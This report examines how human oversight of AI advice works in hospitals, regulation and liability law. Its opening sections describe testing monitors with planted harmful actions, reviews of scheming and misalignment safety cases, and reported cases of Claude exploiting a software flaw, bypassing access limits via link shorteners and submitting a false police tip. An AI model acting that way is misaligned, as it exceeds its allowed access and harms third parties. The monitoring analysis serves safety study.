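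Planted cases are a more practical test, and they are easier to use here than in a hospital because no patient is waiting. Inserting ten realistic harmful actions a day into the records would add at most 1% to the number of flags and show how often the monitor and reviewers catch such actions. It would also roughly double the number of correct flags that reviewers see, which might help them stay alert. The results would apply only to the kinds of harm planted.

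### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes four kinds of less serious cases in which Claude took unintended actions. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on the web pages it could fetch. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact and that it had notified each agency.

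On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October. The police, who had not known about the tip, found it marked as spam in the website's records and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. The police called the delay of more than two months in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

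This is a hard case for a monitor because web agents ordinarily fill in forms. The action was harmful only because the website was real and the information was false, and a monitor without that context would have been unlikely to flag it. Speed also matters, because a detective could have spent days on the tip before Anthropic reported it. The spam label at the receiving end prevented that.

The 81 days include both the time Anthropic took to find the tip and the time it took to tell the police. A safety case should record these separately, because better monitoring would shorten the first, while the second depends on who has to investigate and approve a disclosure.

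Southern reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) that Anthropic responded partly by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations. For those tests, this is probably a stronger safeguard than any reviewer, since it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a flag. It is less useful for agents whose work requires the web.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

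In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, was low. The company had previously rated this risk "very low". In October, METR assessed the report's argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

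METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

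If METR is right, monitoring currently contributes little to the case for safety, and the conclusion could change with the next, more capable model. Anthropic considered it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model had severe, undetected misalignment that affected its behaviour everywhere. Anthropic's argument depends more on such misalignment being very unlikely.

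METR described its review as relatively lightweight. It worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so it did not test the monitors or watch anyone review flags. Anthropic could also veto publication, although METR says that it made no redactions and changed no conclusions. The withheld examples are still a reason to be careful with published safety cases, because a reader who saw only the public version would have thought better of the monitoring than METR did.

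### The counter-case on human oversight

Google DeepMind argued in a published safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. Part of the argument was that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to cause such harm.

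In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) challenged DeepMind's argument with a counter-case, an argument that a safety case does not justify its conclusion. They objected that DeepMind had not specified what the oversight consisted of in practice. They also thought human employees were a poor comparison for AI systems, which can act faster and at greater scale, and may produce more output than people can realistically review. Human reviewers are subject to automation bias, alert fatigue and time pressure, and the AI's output may manipulate them.

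Copies of an AI are more likely than employees to make the same mistake, so a monitor's average performance can be misleading. If the copies take ten harmful actions a day, a monitor that catches 90% of them might catch nine every day. But if all ten actions on a given day come from the same fault, it might catch all of them on nine days and none on the tenth. The second pattern has the same average but is much more dangerous if ten harmful actions together can do something that one cannot.

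The reviewers cited two counterexamples to DeepMind's premise that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm. These were Knight Capital's losses and the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In both cases, a single bad change got through the firm's ordinary controls without any stealth. These cases considerably weaken the premise, but they don't show that an AI agent inside Google would have the access needed to cause something similar.

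The counter-case is weaker evidence that oversight at Google fails, because Barrett and colleagues list ways reviewers can fail but do not measure how often they do. DeepMind had already acknowledged some related weaknesses. Barrett and colleagues also could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it only as research, in which case the gaps would matter less.

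Still, anyone who cites human oversight as evidence that a system is safe bears the burden of proof. DeepMind could answer much of the objection by reporting which actions its monitors see, how many flags each reviewer handles, how long a flag waits for review, and what share of planted harmful actions its staff stop in time.

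## When regulators exempt software because it only advises

Regulators in the US and the EU exempt some advisory software from their stricter rules, partly because a person makes the final decision. Each exemption depends on an assumption about how people use advice, and a safety case would have to support that assumption with evidence.

### The four US criteria

In December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act removed some software from the legal definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices in the US, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how it interprets the change. The current version of this non-binding guidance, from 29 January 2026, replaced one from 6 January and made only a minor correction. Software is not a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

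1. It is not meant to acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from diagnostic tests and monitoring equipment.
2. It is meant to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It is meant to support or give recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

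The first two criteria concern the software's inputs. A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, but the readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern, so software that analyses them is a device. Under the third criterion, the software may inform a professional's judgement but not replace or direct it. Software that advises patients or their carers is not exempt.

The fourth criterion matters most for a safety argument. FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what the software is for, what information it uses, and how they built and tested it. The software should also show the facts about the patient that bear on the recommendation, and point out missing data. One of FDA's examples, software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, fails the fourth criterion because the doctor cannot tell which inputs it used or which most influenced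 the advice.

The example ward's AI would almost certainly count as a medical device. The FDA classes as devices both sepsis alarms and software that analyses hourly heart rate and oxygen readings to warn of deterioration. Warnings about drug interactions and allergies can be exempt.

### One recommendation or several

Under FDA's 2022 guidance, software that gave a single specific recommendation failed the third criterion. The law firm Covington notes that developers therefore seemed to need to list several options even when only one was appropriate. FDA still considers such software a device. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, FDA now uses enforcement discretion, meaning it does not intend to enforce the device rules. For example, a program may recommend one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier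 antibiotics.

FDA does not explain how a developer should decide that only one option is appropriate. The condition is also least reliable when the software's recommendation is wrong. If the software recommends the wrong antibiotic, another option was appropriate, but the doctor sees only the wrong one.

But requiring a list may not have protected patients much, because the radiologists in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues followed wrong advice most often when it came as a ranked list.

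### Long-term risk and the next 24 hours

FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the advice. Several of its examples differ mainly in how urgent the decision is.

| Subject | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA regulates the software as a device |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks and similar events | Risk of future events | Risk of an event in the next 24 hours |
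| Death after a lung transplant, or in hospital | Risk within 90 days and one year, to help plan the transplant | Risk during surgery or the hospital stay, from near-real-time measurements, to guide immediate action |
| Back pain | Choice of care for chronic low back pain | Choice of care after an injury or in another emergency |

Both versions of the heart software use the patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for BNP, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain. They could be equally accurate. But a doctor who sees a high long-term risk can repeat a test, discuss treatment with the patient and recalculate the risk at the next visit, while one who sees a high risk for the next 24 hours may have to decide at once whether to admit the patient. The distinction between long-term and 24-hour risk is therefore a reasonable proxy for whether someone can correct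 an error before it does harm. It resembles the rule that a control-room alarm counts as a safeguard only if the operator has enough time to respond.

Urgency is an imperfect proxy for how much attention a decision gets, because a decision that could wait may still be made quickly. A family doctor in a ten-minute appointment might accept a long-term risk score within seconds. Errors in long-term scores are also harder to discover. If the software wrongly reassures someone who has a heart attack six years later, probably nobody will connect the heart attack to the score.

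Covington notes that FDA does not define "time-critical." One of FDA's example devices predicts hospital admission for heart failure from measurements such as daily heart rate and blood pressure, and FDA gives no time limit for the prediction. A developer whose product falls between the clear cases could describe it as a planning tool to avoid regulation, even if doctors were likely to use it for urgent decisions.

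### Does the ability to review mean that people review?

The fourth criterion depends on what the developer intends. Software could meet it even if most doctors accepted the advice without looking at its basis, as long as the developer had made a proper review possible.

How often doctors review the basis for a program's recommendations can greatly affect how many wrong ones they follow. Suppose a program makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and doctors who review the basis for a wrong recommendation reject it 80% of the time. If they review every recommendation, they follow 20 wrong ones. If they review only three in ten and accept the rest, they follow 76, even though the software and the information on the screen are the same.

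FDA considers automation bias, including both commission and omission errors, and argues that it increases in urgent situations because users have too little time to consider other information. This supports excluding time-critical software from the exemption, but it does not show that people review advice properly when they have time. The trained physicians in Pakistan followed planted errors when working on written cases, with no patient waiting, and the radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning seem not to have checked it closely.

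Omission errors are harder for the fourth criterion to address, because a missing alert has no basis to review. If a drug-interaction checker has no entry for a dangerous combination, explaining its other warnings more clearly will not help a patient who takes that combination.

The criterion also does not address ignored advice, because it is designed to prevent people from relying too much on software. An exempt drug alert could fail because nobody reads it, even if its basis is open to review.

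FDA says developers may sometimes need usability testing to find out whether their software meets the fourth criterion. These tests would be much more informative if developers included some wrong recommendations and counted how many the professionals rejected. Testing only whether professionals can find and understand the explanation measures their ability to review a recommendation, not whether they actually review it.

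### The EU exemption for systems with little influence

The EU's AI Act imposes most of its safety duties on "high-risk" systems. AI can be high-risk because it is a regulated product that needs an outside assessment, such as some medical devices, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because it is used in certain fields, including education, credit scoring and public services. The exemption for systems with little influence on decisions applies only to this second group, so a medical device that warns of a patient's deterioration could not use it.

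The text of the exemption is in the European Commission's *Article 6*. A system for a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". It must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
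- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

Under the Act, a system for a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people, which means automatically evaluating their characteristics or behaviour.

The exemption fits document-sorting software better than software that warns people. The usual safety argument for an alert is that it leads people to do something they would not otherwise do. A provider that makes this argument can hardly also claim that the alert does not materially influence decisions.

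Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the conditions for the exemption set no standard for what the human decision-maker must do, even though people can rely too much on a system that is meant only to support their decisions. The provider assesses its own system, and no authority reviews that assessment before launch. The provider must still document the assessment, give it to the authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. An amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), kept the registration requirement but reduced the information providers must submit.

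The European Commission published draft guidelines in May 2026 on which AI systems count as high-risk under the AI Act. According to the law firm Freshfields, human involvement cannot by itself stop a system from being high-risk under the draft, because classification depends on the system's intended purpose. But human involvement may support an argument that the system performs only a limited or preparatory task. The guidelines are not binding, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes, and only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

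### A duty to make people aware of automation bias

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make effective human oversight possible. This includes enabling the people overseeing a system to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias.

Laux and Ruschemeier criticise Article 14 of the EU AI Act for placing the duty to address automation bias on the provider. The provider controls the software's design and instructions, but the organisation using the software controls other causes of the bias, such as workload. Article 26 requires that organisation to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think the two articles can plausibly be read together, so that both parties have to address the bias.

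Providers may also treat the duty as a requirement to add a warning to the manual. The results from the trained physicians in Pakistan suggest that this would do little. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that providers should have to take measures that make the bias less likely, because the Act requires oversight to be effective. They consider testing each oversight arrangement a possible gold standard, but doubt that lawmakers would impose the cost on every high-risk system.

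Enforcement would be difficult because a single wrong decision rarely proves automation bias. The person might have made the same mistake without the software. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine records of oversight, including the times of decisions. An official who approved a long assessment four seconds after opening it cannot have read it properly.

The Act does not mention the opposite error, rejecting good advice, so providers may have an incentive to make people too sceptical. That could also do harm, since rejecting good advice was the larger problem in the French kidney trial.

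None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to take effect for the listed uses in August 2026, but the 2026 regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The delay was partly due to a lack of technical standards. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had since published one standard, on quality management.

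### When a score counts as a decision

EU limits on automated decisions can cover software that only advises a person. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts significant decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German company that supplies credit scores to lenders. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan.

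The company supplying the score therefore cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR just because someone at the bank makes the final decision. Laux and Ruschemeier read the ruling as covering cases where that person has real power to decide differently. They conclude that an organisation could comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

The SCHUFA test suits a safety case better than the AI Act's exemption does, because a court applying it has to look at how much the score affects the decisions people make. A provider claims the exemption before launch, based on what it intends the system to do.

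Agreement between people and software is not enough to answer that question, because the doctors in the Madrid simulation often agreed with the AI even when its advice was hidden. A bank could measure the score's influence by having staff assess a sample of applications before and after seeing the scores. If they reject 20% of low-scoring applicants before seeing the scores and 90% of the same applicants afterwards, the score is clearly driving the decision.

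### Aviation grades the human role

Aviation regulators do not exempt software from safety certification just because it only advises. Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grades AI by the human's role. At level 1 the AI assists a person, at level 2 the two work as a team, and at level 3 the AI has much greater autonomy. EASA expects less evidence at level 1 than at level 2, but it does not exempt level 1 systems.

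Aircraft certification limits how often warning equipment may fail, even though the equipment only advises pilots. A terrain warning system alerts pilots when they are dangerously close to the ground, but only the pilots can make the aircraft climb. Its designers must still show that false warnings and undetected failures are rare enough, and the permitted rate depends on how serious the consequences would be.

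These limits are useful for the first links in the chain from event to outcome, but they do not cover the whole chain. For example, a limit on equipment failures would not have stopped officials from switching off most of the low-altitude warnings on Guam. Aviation also has an advantage over hospitals because a terrain warning calls for one well-practised response.

The AI Act leaves most of the detail to aviation law. The Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts certain aviation rules, and the European Union extended this duty to more parts of aviation law in 2026.

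### The benefits and costs of exemption

The main argument for lighter rules is that review takes time and money, and patients go without useful tools in the meantime. The National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 guidance, including former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb, worried that developers would deliberately limit their software's capabilities to avoid device regulation. A doctor might then get a worse tool because the better one was too expensive to bring to market. The current commissioner, Martin Makary, has said that FDA is getting out of the way of decision-support tools that doctors find useful.

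European critics make a similar case. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 changes mostly allowed more time. For a program that matches a diagnosis to a published guideline that a doctor can read, a long review might well not be worth the effort.

Whether delay harms patients depends on how staff would use the tool. Suppose the example hospital sees its 10,000 ward patients in a year. If it installed the AI a year later, it would make 24 fewer timely catches if staff are attentive, but 16 more if they are overloaded.

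When regulators exempt software, they may remove the only point at which someone outside the company would ask for evidence of how staff respond to it. But regulation helps only if the regulator asks for that evidence. A review limited to accuracy and explanations would probably have approved the kidney alerts in Connecticut and Rhode Island, because they were almost always correct and a doctor could check them against a blood test. Only a study of what happened to patients could reveal the possible harm at the two non-teaching hospitals.

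A lighter rule could still require some of this evidence. For instance, a regulator could exempt a low-risk tool from full review if its developer tested how often professionals followed wrong advice and published the result. Such a test would cost far less than a trial of patient outcomes, and hospitals could use the results to compare products on more than accuracy.

The current exemptions may even discourage such tests, because a study showing that users rarely disagree with the software could weaken a company's case for being exempt. A US developer is exempt only if it doesn't intend doctors to rely primarily on the software, and an EU provider's exemption may depend on the system not materially influencing decisions.

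## Who is held responsible when advice leads to harm

Regulators relax their rules for some advisory software because a professional makes the final decision. When the decision turns out badly, that professional is also the easiest person to blame. In an invented example from Medical Protection's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026), software wrongly recommends a higher dose of the blood thinner warfarin for a 69-year-old woman. Her family doctor prescribes it, and a week later she is in hospital with a bleed that needs surgery.

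### Cause, blame and liability

Several parties share causal responsibility for the bleed. The developer's software gave the wrong advice, the practice chose to use the software, and the doctor signed the prescription. Douer and Meyer's measure roughly estimates the doctor's share, which is smaller the more the software's output determines what doctors choose.

Moral responsibility depends on what each party knew and could have done differently. The doctor deserves more blame if a glance at the blood test would have exposed the error than if nobody could have found it in a ten-minute appointment. The developer deserves more blame if it knew that the software handled recent illness badly, and so does the practice if it bought the software without checking it. Some blame should therefore shift away from a doctor who followed the advice and had little chance of catching the error.

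Legal responsibility, meaning who a court will order to pay, shifts much less. In England the woman would probably sue the doctor, even if the doctor could have known very little.

An organisation can also assign responsibility before anything goes wrong, for example by naming the nurse who answers alerts on each shift. This can prevent harm directly. Blame afterwards affects safety only through what people learn from it or do to avoid being blamed.

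### Liability sinks and moral crumple zones

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence* that clinicians may absorb liability for AI advice, as a heat sink absorbs heat from a machine, even when they had no control over how the advice was produced. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had earlier described a "moral crumple zone", in which the human operator takes the blame and the technology escapes it, whereas a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

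Lawton and colleagues give an example from driving. In many Tesla collisions, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact. No driver can recover a car safely in that time, yet under British law the driver would probably be liable.

Clinicians are exposed to liability mainly because they are easier to sue than developers. A patient who sues a developer has to find and prove a defect in software that even experts may struggle to interpret. A negligence claim against a clinician needs less evidence. The clinician's employer usually pays, under a rule called vicarious liability, so the patient also has a defendant with money. But the patient still has to show that the clinician was at fault. The clinician can ask a court to make the developer contribute, but has the same difficulty proving a defect, and the developer's contract may rule out such claims.

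Apart from the financial costs, clinicians involved in a serious error sometimes develop depression or post-traumatic stress. Lawton and colleagues expect this distress to be worse when nobody can explain why the AI was wrong, because clinicians often cope by learning from the mistake.

The paper describes a risk but does not count cases in which clinicians bore the liability. Lawton and colleagues had funding from the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims and would benefit if developers paid more of those claims. Still, the legal obstacles they describe do not depend on who funded the research.

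Under the Bolam test, English courts generally don't find a doctor negligent for following a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. If following the software becomes accepted practice, a doctor who follows a wrong recommendation might not be found negligent. A patient who also can't sue the developer would then receive no compensation.

### Damned either way

Clinicians who receive advice from AI face what Medical Protection calls a bind. They can be blamed for following wrong advice because they made the final decision, but if they reject correct advice, there is a record that the system showed them the right answer.

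An experiment with mock jurors supports the second half of it. Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 members of the public two invented lawsuits against radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed abnormality in the chest. Each participant read one of five versions, which differed in whether the radiologist had used AI, what the AI had found and whether the participant learned its error rate. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for the brain bleed:

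| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its all-clear results are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

The radiologist missed the bleed in every version of the case, but participants judged the radiologist more harshly, by nearly 20 points, when an AI had found it than when no AI was used. Participants were more lenient when they learned the AI's error rate, and Bernstein says this also helped radiologists who had contradicted the AI. He suspects that many people otherwise assume AI is always right.

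Hindsight probably contributes to jurors blaming radiologists for missed abnormalities. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone has pointed out an abnormality, jurors can see it themselves and find it hard to excuse a specialist who missed it. When an AI marks an abnormality on a scan, the mark stays there for jurors to see.

On the example ward, a nurse who dismissed a correct alert at setting A could argue that 86% of the alerts were false. That figure helps show whether the dismissal was reasonable, but only if the hospital has measured it and will disclose it. It does not excuse a nurse who never looked at the patient, because the odds of deterioration are still eight times higher after an alert than before it.

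Participants read written cases and did not hear witnesses or deliberate, so the percentages do not predict real verdicts. They also apply less directly in England, where judges decide negligence claims. But an earlier experiment with 2,000 US adults had broadly similar findings. It suggested that doctors who follow AI advice to give a non-standard treatment are probably safer from lawsuits than many people think, according to Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*.

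The radiologist's routine also affects whether people hold them responsible. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up in March 2026 with 282 participants, who read a similar brain-bleed case in which the AI was right and the radiologist wrong. When the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (75%) found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist had also read it beforehand.

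Reading the scan twice changed the verdict, although the patient suffered brain damage in both versions. A hospital might adopt the routine for legal protection. The routine could also help patients, since a first reading without AI may catch things the AI misses, but the experiment did not test this. A safety case therefore cannot cite the experiment as evidence that patients are safer.

### The law in England and the United States

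A negligence claim has to show that the defendant owed the patient a duty of care, fell below the required standard and caused the harm. Phillips (2026), in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*, argues that negligence law has the advantage of flexibility, because a court can examine everyone involved. It could blame a hospital that bought and deployed a tool carelessly as well as a manufacturer that exaggerated how well it worked. But courts have not yet built up a body of decisions on medical AI, so nobody knows what standard they will apply. Guidance from professional bodies may fill part of the gap, because courts take it into account.

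Those decisions may not come for years. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* reports Berlin's finding that, in one Illinois county, the first lawsuit over ultrasound came more than 10 years after its introduction, and the first over MRI came after 4 years.

Under England's Consumer Protection Act 1987, manufacturers must pay for harm from defective products even if they were careful, but the Act does not appear to cover software supplied on its own. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing product liability law. Healthcare Management's *Clinicians 'unfairly exposed' to costly AI negligence claims* reports that NHS Resolution, which handles claims against the health service in England, is drafting guidance on AI.

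Medical Protection wants Parliament to classify AI systems as products, so that developers are liable for defects without proof of fault. It argues that this would make doctors more willing to use AI and give developers more reason to make it safe. It does not ask for doctors to be exempt from liability. In its warfarin example, the doctor remains responsible for prescribing, but Medical Protection wants the developer to share the liability.

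In most US states, makers of prescription drugs and medical devices often have an additional defence, the learned-intermediary doctrine. Under it, a manufacturer meets its duty to warn by adequately warning the doctor, and does not have to warn the patient directly. The doctrine assumes that the doctor will weigh the warning and pass on what matters, so it tends to move responsibility towards the doctor. It doesn't protect a manufacturer whose warning was inadequate, and it is unclear how far courts will extend it to advisory software.

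### The new EU rules

The EU has already made the change that Medical Protection wants. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Developers can also be liable for unsafe updates and cannot exclude their liability by contract. A court may presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if this is at least probable and the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult for the patient to prove.

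Each member state has to write the directive into national law by 9 December, and several looked likely to be late. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), lawyers at Reed Smith, surveyed all 27 in September and found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports later developments in Germany and Austria.

| Country | Progress | As of |
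|---|---|---|
| Germany | Parliament passed the law on 8 October; published on 27 October | 4 December |
| Austria | Consultation on a draft closed on 12 November; no government bill in parliament | 4 December |
| Netherlands | Bill in parliament | September |
| Italy | Draft legislation | September |
| France | Working group; no published draft | September |
| Spain | No known public progress | September |

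A directive does not by itself create rights between private parties, so patients in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on the old law for a while. National versions will also differ. Finland and Sweden, for example, propose to drop "excessive" from the test for presuming a defect, which may make claims easier there. Medical Protection expects the directive to apply in Northern Ireland but not in Great Britain.

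Many hospitals will see no immediate change, because products already on the market stay under the old rules. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update may bring an older product under the new rules. Januschewsky adds that anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and supplies it again can be liable as a manufacturer. A hospital that plans to retrain a vendor's model and share it with neighbouring hospitals may therefore want legal advice first.

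The directive may also help fewer patients than its supporters hope, because a wrong output is not necessarily a defect. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. If a vendor states that its AI detects 80% of deteriorating patients, a single miss does not show that the AI is defective. A patient would have a stronger case if the AI detected only 35% of deteriorating patients of their age and the vendor had not disclosed this.

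Causation is a further obstacle to holding the developer liable, because an alert prevents harm only if staff act on it. With the attentive staff from the first ward example, an alert raises the chance of a timely catch from 50% to 77.5%. An alert would therefore have saved about 55% of the patients whom both the AI and the staff missed, assuming alerts never make staff miss someone they would otherwise have caught. If staff act on only half of correct alerts, it would have saved 25%. A court that asks whether an alert would more likely than not have prevented the harm could therefore hold the developer liable at the hospital with attentive staff but not at the other, for the same miss by the same software.

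The EU has no separate liability law for AI. *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European Commission formally withdrew its proposal for one in October 2025. A year later, lawmakers were divided over reviving such rules, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

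### What fear of blame does to safety

Liability belongs in a safety case because it can change how people respond to advice. If professionals face more personal risk from rejecting an AI's advice than from accepting it, they have a reason to accept its mistakes. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers behind the mock-juror studies, says that radiologists have incentives not to disagree with AI. Patients then have to go through the worry and discomfort of further tests.

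Such defensive compliance is not always harmful. Suppose nurses at setting A act on half of the correct alerts and 10% of the false ones, for a total of 178 responses, and catch 120 of the 200 deteriorating patients. If fear of discipline makes them act on all 1,140 alerts, and they have time to do so, they catch 180, or 60 more patients for 962 more responses. This could be worthwhile if a response means ten minutes at the bedside. If it means a course of antibiotics, 980 patients would receive drugs they do not need, and the human check that the safety case relied on would be gone.

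Developers have defensive incentives too, since liability for missed patients would give them another reason to prefer a low alert threshold. If a miss costs the developer 100 times as much as a false alarm, the cost rule gives a threshold of about 1%, compared with 4.8% for a hospital with a ratio of 20. The developer can then show that it sent a warning, and the nurse has to explain why nobody acted on it. This weakens Medical Protection's argument that developer liability will produce safer tools. Liability might make tools safer where the harm comes from wrong recommendations, but with alerts it could also increase alert fatigue, unless courts treat excessive false alarms as a defect.

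There is good evidence that clinicians fear lawsuits. *Radiologist burnout* cites a Society of Breast Imaging survey in which over 52% of respondents named this fear as a source of stress. There is much less direct evidence on how it changes their response to AI. A hospital could look for such evidence in its own records, for example by checking whether staff dismiss fewer false alerts after a complaint or disciplinary case.

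### Information or recommendations

The Shared CAIRE project asked whether a different kind of support would put clinicians in a better position. Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), in *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’*, describe how NHS doctors in diabetes care and obstetrics held simulated consultations with actors as patients. They had to decide, for instance, whether to start a patient on insulin or advise a caesarean section. Each doctor did three consultations, using three of six arrangements chosen at random:

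- no AI
- a recommendation alone, which the researchers consider the usual design
- relevant information, such as the risk of a complication, with no recommendation
- a recommendation with supporting information
- two designs in which the AI also converses with the patient

The AI was a mock-up, which let the researchers control its output. They interviewed the doctors afterwards and asked other clinicians to judge the transcripts, much as expert witnesses might under the Bolam test.

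Doctors generally preferred information without a recommendation. Some said that a yes-or-no answer ignored what the patient wanted, or made a difficult choice look simple. Others found disagreement with the AI unsettling, and one said, "It made me second guess myself quite a lot." The doctors and patient representatives agreed that the clinician would be liable whatever the AI had advised. The researchers therefore recommend that AI tools give clinicians only information until lawmakers reform product liability.

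This shows how advice feels to the person receiving it, but preference is a weak guide to safety. In the radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, accuracy improved most when the advice gave a single diagnosis and its reasoning, which is a recommendation. Removing the recommendation does not remove the discomfort, since one diabetes doctor described disagreeing with the information-only design as "unpleasant". The foundation that funded the project belongs to the Medical Protection Society.

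On Liu and Liu's scale, the proposal would move a tool from A1, where it advises, to A0, where it informs. This is harder to do with warnings. A doctor in a consultation can read a table of risks, but a nurse cannot keep reading risk scores for every patient on the ward. Somebody has to decide which scores justify an interruption, and any alert implies that the nurse should do something. CONCERN's coloured icons are closer to information, though a red icon still suggests that the nurse should act.

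### The case for keeping professionals answerable

There are good reasons to leave much of the responsibility with the professional. A doctor who is answerable for a prescription has a reason to check it, and often has information the software lacks. Patients also have someone to question and, if necessary, sue, whereas a developer, as Phillips points out, may be abroad or insolvent. One patient representative in the Shared CAIRE project expected that people would always want to blame a person in the end, "not a thing".

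Lawton and colleagues propose "clinician responsibility plus", in which clinicians remain responsible but developers and the organisations that deploy AI share liability. In a European survey of radiologists cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to be legally responsible when AI contributes to harm, and another 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

Holding people responsible improves care only when they could have acted differently. Blaming a nurse who dismissed an alert without reading it may make other nurses more careful. But if the nurse had twelve alerts waiting and no help, blame will mostly teach others to write defensive notes, and it leaves the hospital's staffing unexamined. Knowing whom to hold responsible also does little for a patient if that person wasn't negligent. Shared liability therefore seems better than either extreme, although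 it complicates lawsuits, and patients may wait longer while the defendants argue over their shares.

### What to assign in advance

A hospital can decide who does what, though it cannot determine how a court will divide liability. It could start from the EU's code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), these companies have to allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. A hospital has to make more specific decisions for a ward alert.

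| Decision | Who might hold it | What to settle beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the threshold | A hospital committee that includes ward staff and patients | The assumed cost of a miss relative to a false alarm, and who may change it |
| Receiving alerts | A named role on every shift, with a deputy | How soon to respond, and what the nurse may do before a doctor arrives |
| Dismissing an alert | The nurse or doctor who has assessed the patient | What to record, and when someone looks at the patient again |
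| Switching the system off | The senior clinician on duty | Whom to tell, how staff will watch patients meanwhile, and who restarts it |
| Accepting an update | The hospital's clinical safety lead | What the vendor must disclose, and who can refuse |

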